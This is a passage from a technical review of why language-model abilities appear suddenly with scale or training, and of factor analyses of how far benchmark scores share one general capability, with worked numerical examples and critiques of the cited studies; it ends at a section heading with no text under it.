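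Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it improved even before the threshold. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that ignores the question scores 1.5 if it always gives option A a probability of 100%, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. A model can therefore halve its Brier score without any knowledge of the subject. Only a score below 0.75 shows that the model is using the question, and the models' scores fell below 0.75 at the threshold.

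Scores were flat until the loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. A forecaster who extended the flat part would have been wrong, so the result counts as sudden under the extrapolation definition, even though no single step was large.

A loss threshold also implies a size threshold. With a fixed amount of training data, loss follows a scaling law, and setting the loss below a threshold *η* gives a minimum number of parameters:

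$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N>N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Here *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants. Because *α* is small, the predicted size is very sensitive to the threshold. If *α* is 0.08, a 10% error in *η* − *L*∞ changes the size by a factor of 1.1^12.5, or about 3.3.

The evidence for the bend is limited. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, but all of them stayed near chance on the four tasks, so only the three large runs show the crossing. They checked their results against LLaMA only on question answering and common-sense tasks, where they had found no threshold. They applied continuous metrics only to the two exams, not to GSM8K, where an answer takes several correct steps and all-or-nothing scoring could account for the flat stretch. The value 2.2 applies only to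 their text and tokenizer.

### Many small skills, learned in order of use

A loss threshold dates the change without explaining what the model has learned. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the *k*-th quantum helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1). If each missing quantum adds the same loss on the tokens that need it, a model with *n* quanta has an average loss of roughly

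$$L_n\approx L_\infty+c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *c* is a constant. This is the familiar smooth scaling law, even though every quantum arrives all at once.

For example, suppose skill *k* matters for 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of all tokens, which is a half for the first skill, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. These shares add up to 1 and approximate a power law with *α* = 1. The loss on a token is 1 if the model lacks the relevant skill and 0 otherwise. Once the model has learned the first *n* skills, its average loss is exactly 1/(*n* + 1).

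| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need skill 10 | Score on a test split equally among skills 2, 10, 25 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.250 | 1 | 25% |
| 7 | 0.125 | 1 | 25% |
| 15 | 0.063 | 0 | 50% |
| 31 | 0.031 | 0 | 75% |
| 63 | 0.016 | 0 | 100% |

The average loss halves from each model to the next, with no visible jump when a model learns skill 10. Only one token in 110 depends on that skill, so learning it lowers the average by just 0.009. On those tokens, however, the loss drops from 1 to 0 in one step, and no continuous metric could smooth that out. A benchmark that depends on several skills of different rarity improves much more evenly. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling predictions that depend on one quantum monogenic and those that depend on several polygenic.

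They first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve a puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. As the networks grew, total loss fell along a power law, while individual puzzles went from unsolved to solved over a narrow range of sizes. Because they had built discrete skills into the data, the result shows only that the mechanism can work.

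The evidence from real text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. The team also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how the smallest model's weights would have to change to predict each one better. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the match is loose.

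The main difficulty with this theory is that it can fit almost any curve. If a token's loss falls gradually, one can always say that many quanta contribute to it. Michaud and colleagues admit that it might be simpler to assume the underlying learning is smooth. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

The order and timing of learning are also in doubt. In the quantization model, a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, though it accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters. The paper's rival "Domino" model also assumes discrete skills, but predicts the same scaling exponent for steps as for parameters, which seems closer to published results.

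### Chance differences between training runs

Large models are so expensive that developers rarely train the same one twice with different random seeds. Zhao and colleagues, whose counting task showed how much the seed can matter, also trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups: some could add the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, more of the runs succeeded.

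In a simplified version, failed runs score 5 and successful runs score 85:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Mean score | 13 | 25 | 37 | 53 | 65 | 77 |
| Most common score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The mean rises by 12 to 16 points at each step, but a developer who trains one model per size sees only a series of 5s and 85s. If the runs are independent, about 46% of such model lines will show one clean jump from 5 to 85. Slightly more than half will fall back from 85 to 5 at least once, which would not happen if the threshold were fixed. Zhao and colleagues think this is why scores on some BIG-bench tasks go up and down as models get larger.

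In their addition results, as in the table, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. However, the first successful runs appeared abruptly, when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. So the task required a minimum capacity, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

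The team couldn't do hundreds of full training runs with larger models, so they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Beyond 20%, all of them scored around chance or better, which all runs of the larger model already did at 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

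A score of zero on MMLU is worse than guessing and means the model isn't giving valid answers. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that also attributes MMLU's original jump to the format. But Du and colleagues found that performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start in the same models that were stuck at chance on MMLU. They think MMLU's greater difficulty explains the delay.

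The Qwen experiment is also relevant to loss thresholds. Across the 80 runs, overall training loss formed a single smooth peak, while MMLU scores formed two. Two models can therefore have similar training loss but very different abilities, at least near the point where an ability appears. This conflicts with Du and colleagues' claim that models with equal loss perform equally well, but doesn't refute it, because partly reset models may behave differently from models trained from scratch.

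More capacity can also make the outcome more extreme. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one. Three-layer models clustered around 70% on a test that separated the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

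Chance explains why similar models end up with different abilities, but not why a run succeeds or fails outright instead of partly succeeding.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. The average stayed flat until about 3 × 10²² FLOP, when scores on the easy questions began to rise again and both groups improved together.

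In a made-up example, five models score 30, 36, 32, 45 and 60 on easy questions and 20, 14, 18, 25 and 40 on hard ones. The average is 25, 25, 25, 35 and 50, which looks like an ability that starts at the fourth model, even though the scores on both groups of questions were changing before that.

Wu and Lo used a continuous score based on the share of probability a model gives to the correct option. Under this score, the performance curves for MMLU and a BIG-bench arithmetic task still bent sharply, while the curve for a Persian question-answering task became smooth. The opposed trends appeared to different degrees on all six multiple-choice tasks they studied.

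They suggest that hard questions contain a distraction which models learn to fall for before they learn to avoid it. Their example from MMLU asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would fit if the question had no "doesn't". But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", which is a plausible choice only if the model has taken the "doesn't" into account, so the example gives little support to the idea that models ignored the negation.

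For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises because of overfitting, and falls again as the network grows. This explanation doesn't suit language models well because, as Du and colleagues note, models in pre-training usually underfit their data.

A more basic problem is how Wu and Lo define difficulty. They rank questions by how well the models below the threshold did on them. One of the "easiest" questions asks roughly how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. The smaller models may have leaned towards the right option by luck. If larger models lose such leanings, their scores will drift down towards chance on "easy" questions and up on "hard" ones. The sorting could then produce part of the pattern, though not the early rise on easy questions or the early fall on hard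 ones. Ranking the questions with one set of small models and plotting the results of another would reduce the problem.

### Jumps inside a single training run

The clearest measurements of sudden learning come from following one model through training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one test, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints, within about 1,000 of the run's 143,000 steps.

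Probability is a continuous score, so exact-match scoring cannot have created this jump. A graph of probability can still hide early progress, because a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% looks flat unless the axis is logarithmic.

The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use for the next prediction. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model needed to copy. The researchers then inserted attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. They recovered more of the improvement as they changed more heads, and changing up to 16 recovered most of it. So the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the task once it attended to the right tokens.

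All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the step at which they learned it depended on the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

A jump during training may not show up when researchers compare finished models, as with the ability that Olsson and colleagues tracked. Whether it does depends on when training stops. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model learn a task at steps 100,000, 60,000 and 30,000, respectively. If all three train for 143,000 steps, all can do the task, and a graph of performance against model size is flat. If training stops at step 50,000, only the large model can do it, and the graph shows a threshold, even though each model learns the same way in both cases.

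Random timing could also produce the two groups that Zhao and colleagues found, because when training stops at a fixed step, some runs have jumped and others haven't. But random timing can't be the whole explanation, since they trained their small addition models until performance on the training data had levelled off.

Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for the quantization model, but one of their experiments suggests that frequency alone does not set the order of learning. They trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The models learned this with rows of up to 256 cells, but made no progress in 10,000 steps with rows of 512. The pattern was just as simple and common in the longer rows, but the relevant cells were harder to find. When they steered attention towards the right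 cells, the period without progress shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

This evidence all comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters and from elementary tasks. The team also measured single prompts, because the jump comes at slightly different steps for different prompts. A benchmark with thousands of questions would average these jumps into a more gradual rise. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, describes something similar in large-scale pre-training, where models go from memorising to generalising at different times for different kinds of data.

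### Reasoning models and all-or-nothing rewards

Developers now train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when an automatic check accepts its answer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes runs in which the share of training problems that the model solved completely stayed flat for a long time, then rose abruptly. This happened with Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls, and with the larger Nemotron-14B on another set of puzzles. In one of the Qwen runs, performance later collapsed.

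The measure is all-or-nothing, so the scoring alone could make steady progress look abrupt. But in reinforcement learning, the same check also determines the reward, which makes it a real cause of sudden learning. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, there is only a 0.6% chance that any of those attempts earns a reward. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 47%. Learning can therefore speed up greatly while accuracy still looks close to zero.

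*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) works this out mathematically for a mixture of short and long problems. The model masters the short ones first, and what it learns from them gradually helps with the longer ones. If the gap in length is small, the model progresses smoothly to the longer problems, but if the gap is large, it receives almost no reward on them for a long time and then improves rapidly.

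*RL Grokking Recipe* presents its results as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures, as well as sharpen those a model already has. A plateau near zero can't settle this, because the starting model may already succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Sampling that model many thousands of times before training, as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil, would help distinguish a new ability from a rare one that became common.

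### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not require:

| Explanation | What to test | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Bring models of different sizes to the same loss, with several seeds each | All start to improve at the same loss | Models with equal loss differ widely |
| Discrete skills | Make one skill more common in the training data and leave the rest alone | The jump on that skill comes at a smaller size, while average loss barely changes | The jump stays where it was |
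| Chance between runs | Train many seeds at a size close to the jump | Scores form two groups, and the proportions shift with size | Scores form one group that moves as a whole |
| Opposed trends | Rank questions by difficulty using a separate set of models | Easy and hard questions move in opposite directions while the average is flat | Every group is flat before the jump |
| Abrupt change in training | Save checkpoints often and plot log-probabilities for each run separately | Each run jumps at its own step | The rise becomes gradual at finer spacing |

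More than one of these explanations can apply to the same benchmark. For example, a model may learn a skill abruptly, at a training step that depends on chance but comes earlier on average in larger models. The average score over many runs would then rise smoothly with model size, even though no single model learned the skill gradually.

One set of experiments could cover most of the table if it trained several seeds at each size, saved frequent checkpoints, and recorded the probability of every answer option on every question. The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used already provide the seeds and checkpoints for models of up to 410 million parameters. For the largest models, the test for chance is the hardest to carry out because repeated training is expensive.

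## Testing whether one common factor explains a battery

To tell whether a jump is specific to one benchmark or shared by the whole battery, researchers need to know how much the benchmarks have in common. They measure this with factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on mental tests.

Testing for a common factor also has a practical purpose. Ilić and Gignac (2024) argue in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that a reliable general factor would justify summarizing a model with one overall score.

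### From scores to correlations

The researcher first standardises the score matrix to remove differences in units and average difficulty between benchmarks. For each benchmark, they subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so a value of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the average model in the sample.

Differences in the shape of benchmarks' score curves can lower the correlation between them, even when they rank models identically. Suppose five models, from weakest to strongest, score 20, 60, 90, 95 and 96 on an easy benchmark and 0, 1, 2, 20 and 60 on a hard one. The order is the same on both, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only 0.57, because the easy scores rise most among the weak models and the hard scores among the strong ones. In a large battery, this can produce one factor for easy benchmarks and another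 for hard ones, even if scores on both depend on a single ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses rank correlations for this reason. Converting percentages to log-odds also helps.

Most score matrices have gaps because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. A researcher can drop models with missing scores, calculate each correlation from the models that have scores on both benchmarks, or fill the gaps with estimates. Dropping models shrinks the sample. Correlations calculated pair by pair each describe a different set of models, so they can contradict one another.

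Filling in missing scores changes the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.7, and a third of the scores on each are missing at random. Filling every gap with the benchmark's average lowers the correlation to about 0.47. Predicting the missing scores from the other benchmark raises it, to about 0.77 if only one of the two has gaps, because the predicted scores follow the relationship between the benchmarks more closely than real scores would.

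### Components and common factors

Researchers can then summarise the correlations in two ways. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each sum is called a component, and its variance is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

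If five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first component weights them equally and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. The other four eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The first component accounts for 3.8 out of 5, or 76% of the variance. The baseline for comparison is 20% rather than 0%, because even with five uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for a fifth of the variance.

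PCA divides up all the variance, including noise and the peculiarities of single benchmarks. The common-factor model separates those from what the benchmarks share:

$$x=\Lambda f+e$$

Here *x* is the list of one model's standardised scores, and *f* is its list of values on the common factors, which nobody observes directly. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, showing how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The last term, *e*, is whatever remains of each score: measurement error, and any skill that only that benchmark requires. The model assumes that these remainders are unrelated to the factors and to each other, so all correlation between benchmarks must come from the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlation matrix *R* is

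$$R=\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}+\Psi$$

where Ψ contains only the variances of the remainders.

With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In the example, every loading must be √0.7, or about 0.84. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives its communality, the share of its variance that comes from the common factor. Here that share is 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the benchmark's uniqueness.

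The same five benchmarks therefore give three different percentages. The first component accounts for 76% of the total variance, while the common factor accounts for 70% of the total variance and 100% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Readers can't properly interpret a claim that one factor "explains 75%" without knowing which of these measures it uses.

### How many factors to keep

The simplest retention rule, the Kaiser rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component below 1 accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. Another method is to draw a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and look for the point where the curve flattens. People often disagree about where that point is.

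Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same shape. For 50 models and five benchmarks, random numbers give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.5 and a second of about 1.2. In the example, the largest eigenvalue, 3.8, is far above 1.5 and the second, 0.3, is far below 1.2, so there is one factor. The Kaiser rule gives the same answer here, but it finds too many factors when a battery has nearly as many benchmarks as models. In a table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue would be a little above 3, and well over a dozen would exceed 1.

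Some researchers instead keep adding factors until the factors together explain a fixed share of the total variance, such as 85%. In the example, that would require three components (cumulatively 76%, 82% and 88%), although the correlations come from only one factor.

### Rotation, and what the loadings mean

With more than one factor, the loadings are not unique, because researchers can rotate the factors, replacing them with weighted sums of the original ones, without changing how well the model fits. They usually choose a rotation that gives each benchmark a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest. An orthogonal rotation, such as varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique one, such as oblimin, lets them correlate.

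Suppose a battery has three maths and three language benchmarks, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between groups. The eigenvalues are 3.8, 1.4 and four of 0.2. All of the following descriptions reproduce the correlations exactly:

| Description | Loadings of each maths benchmark | Loadings of each language benchmark | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast between maths and language | 0.77 and 0.45 | 0.77 and −0.45 | 60% and 20% |
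| Two factors, correlated at 0.5 | 0.89 on maths | 0.89 on language | 80% together |
| A general factor and a separate factor for each group | 0.63 general, 0.63 maths | 0.63 general, 0.63 language | 40% general, 20% for each group |

The last description is a bifactor model. Depending on the description, the battery has two or three factors, and the general factor either explains 60% of the variance, explains 40%, or is absent. With larger batteries, one description can fit better than another, but often only slightly.

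Every benchmark in this battery also correlates positively with every other, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. This pattern mathematically guarantees that the first principal component has positive weights on all the benchmarks, so those weights are no extra evidence for a single ability.

### Batteries with one dominant factor

Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) provide the clearest recent example in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They fitted the common-factor model to 156 language models' scores on ten current benchmarks from the website Artificial Analysis. They used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors and kept one, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

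The highest loading was 0.94, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The lowest was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Squaring these loadings gives communalities of 89% and 59%, and the average over all ten benchmarks is the reported 75%. So even in a battery with one strong factor, that factor leaves about two fifths of the variation on Humanity's Last Exam unexplained.

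Epoch AI found a similar pattern in more varied data. Its figures for 17 benchmarks show a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs within the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (The methods note has these two medians reversed, apparently by mistake, and refers to 15 benchmarks.) If a maths benchmark mainly measured a separate maths ability, the gap between the two medians should be much larger.

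Single correlations in this set can be very unreliable because some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 cases. The median over many pairs is more reliable, but the pairs are not independent. The models also come from different years, and Epoch AI points out that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

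Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the institute's single capability scale. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. To fill the gaps, Epoch converted scores to log-odds and averaged the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its twelve largest weights ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single benchmark dominated it. (These weights are on a different scale from loadings. In the example with five benchmarks, each weight is 0.45 while each loading on the component is 0.87.)

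In a parallel analysis, the second component was only just above the level of noise. It has positive weights on tests of agents, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard maths problems. The top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic is known to focus on coding agents, which makes the component more believable than its size alone would. However, the method of filling in missing scores could have strengthened it. If a Claude model has no score on an agent test, its estimate may come largely from other Claude models, so a peculiarity of a few tested models can spread to the whole family.

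### Batteries with several factors

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public battery. The models were mostly versions of GPT-3 and its contemporaries. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which weighs improved fit against added complexity, indicated three factors. After rotating them obliquely, the researchers interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

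The three factors don't rule out a dominant general one. An average correlation of 0.56 among 27 tasks implies a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 26 × 0.56, or about 15.6, which is 58% of the variance. That is at least as large as the first component in Epoch's data. The rotated factors were also correlated with each other, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling, though the sample is small enough that the true value of the last correlation could be zero.

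The evidence for three separate factors is weaker. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. In the published scores for the reasoning factor, two successive versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.6 and 3.1, the next model scored 1.0, and 23 of the 29 models scored between −0.6 and 0. The reasoning tasks may therefore correlate largely because those two closely related models did well on all of them. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, and again found three factors. But they used the same 29 models, so this check could not show whether the pattern holds for other models.

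One of their findings is evidence against a single ability. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). The tasks behind the language-modelling factor mostly measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, which instruction tuning can make worse. A battery without such tasks would not show this trade-off.

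Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept the most factors, eight, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 benchmarks, and their factors include long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number by combining the Kaiser rule with a threshold of 85% of the variance, and used language models to help name the factors.

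Some of the eight factors are weak. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variation on any benchmark. But the factors changed little when the team removed 30% of the models at random and refitted all eight. The new factors pointed within 14 degrees of the old ones, so it is unlikely that a handful of models produced them. A stable factor can still be narrow, for example if it reflects a group of very similar tests, and the researchers do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

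Maimon and colleagues also compared the factors with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers. For the 13 models with both factor scores and an Arena ranking, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ranking. The average of the principal components had a correlation of only 0.28. They take this difference as evidence for the common-factor model over PCA, but it is hard to interpret because the sign of each principal component is arbitrary, so their average has no clear meaning. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86, although the researchers attribute this to a small group of tasks that resemble what Arena users ask for.

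### Comparing structures question by question

The studies described so far all start from total scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead used individual answers from 4,287 entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks contain over 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once, so the team repeatedly sampled questions and combined the results.

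They used confirmatory factor analysis to compare six structures. In this method, researchers state in advance which questions may depend on which factors, then check how well that structure reproduces the data. In the table, misfit is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), for which lower is better. Prediction is the chance that the fitted structure gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, in data held back from the fitting. Random guessing would score 0.50.

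| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

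The model with separate factors predicts answers well but fits worst, because it implies that different benchmarks don't correlate at all. The most flexible model fits best but predicts answers much less well, which is a sign of overfitting. The team prefers the bifactor model as the best compromise. It fitted significantly better than every simpler model in all the question samples, though on these two measures it is only slightly better than the model in which benchmark factors depend on a general factor.

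The bifactor model can also show what each benchmark measures beyond general ability. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, describes how far differences in estimated factor scores reflect real differences between models. It was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the factor specific to IFEval (a test of following instructions) and 0.62 for the factor specific to a set of hard maths problems. It was below 0.30 for the factors specific to the other four benchmarks, which include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In samples of this size, those four benchmarks therefore provided little information about a model beyond its general ability.

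Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The flexible ones still fitted well, so a good fit doesn't show that benchmark labels correspond to separate abilities. Some pairs of questions also remained correlated after allowing for all the factors, which breaks the assumption that the factors explain all the correlation between questions. Shared answer formats are one possible cause.

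### Why the counts run from one to eight

| Study | Data | How the researchers chose the structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | PCA with parallel analysis | One component, and a borderline second |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
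| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 entries, 6 benchmarks, single answers | Comparison of six structures | One general and six specific factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |

The studies find different numbers of factors partly because they use different rules for deciding how many to keep. The two that used parallel analysis found one clear dimension, while the study that found eight factors used the two rules most likely to keep too many. Running parallel analysis on the data of Maimon and colleagues would be an easy check. Their use of uncorrelated factors also affects the result, because rotation then spreads a general factor's variance over the others.

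The choice of benchmarks probably matters just as much. In the example with three maths and three language benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is 1.4. With only one of the language benchmarks, it would fall to 0.74 and the Kaiser rule would keep a single factor, even though the models' abilities would be just as uneven. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks mostly test difficult reasoning, knowledge and coding. The 44 used by Maimon and colleagues include sentiment analysis, summarisation and tests of social bias, and some kinds of task have several benchmarks, so more groups of benchmarks could form their own factors.

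Missing scores can raise or lower the first component's share, depending on how they are filled in. In the five-benchmark example, if a third of the scores were missing and were replaced with averages, the share would fall from 76% to 57%. Replacing them with estimates based on similar models would tend to raise it. Reports should state what fraction of the score matrix was empty and repeat the analysis on the complete part.

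Near-duplicate models cause a different problem because they can inflate the number of factors found. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If a researcher with 30 models and ten benchmarks enters every model twice, the correlations don't change, but parallel analysis now compares them with random data for 60 models. The second eigenvalue of the random data falls from about 1.7 to about 1.5, so a factor with an eigenvalue of 1.6 now passes the test without any new information. Related models can also create a factor by sharing an unusual strength or weakness. To check for this, a researcher can keep one model per family or leave out whole families in turn.

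These studies mostly agree that benchmark scores have a large shared dimension, but they differ on how many smaller dimensions are worth separating from it.

### What a dominant factor does not prove

A dominant factor is a pattern in the differences between models, and several causes could produce it. Epoch AI contrasts two of them. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work, but developers with more money and data improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Model size and release date could also produce a shared factor, because newer and larger models tend to do better on everything.

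In the deep world, but not necessarily in the contingent one, a better model should also do better on a task that no developer has worked on. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark, but notes that outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on. It regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not bring exceptional results in advanced maths.

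Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles based on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern. Scores on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is at most a hint that the general factor doesn't extend to every kind of task. The models' average across all three of the study's psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark average.

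Even when a battery has a strong general factor, models can show trade-offs that an overall score would hide. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up for chat-style instructions scored higher on the factor specific to IFEval but tended to score lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

The size of the factor also doesn't show whether progress is sudden. Factor analysis ignores the order in which developers built the models, so the same 76% could come from a steady series of improvements or from one large leap by half the models. It can, however, help locate a jump. In the example with five benchmarks, suppose a new model's results on four of them place it one standard deviation above average on the common factor. Its expected score on the fifth is then 0.84. If it scores 2.5, the excess is about 1.7, or three times the typical size of the remainder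 (√0.3, about 0.55). That would point to something specific to the fifth benchmark, such as targeted training, leaked questions or a threshold in the scoring. If all five scores had risen together, the jump would be in the common factor, and explaining it would require knowing how that factor had changed with compute or time.

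## Separating the common factor from model size and release date

Model size and release date can create a common factor on their own. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. In the same way, two benchmarks can rank models similarly because larger and newer models do better on both, even if the benchmarks test otherwise unrelated skills.

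*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu's price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models.

### Removing a trend from the scores

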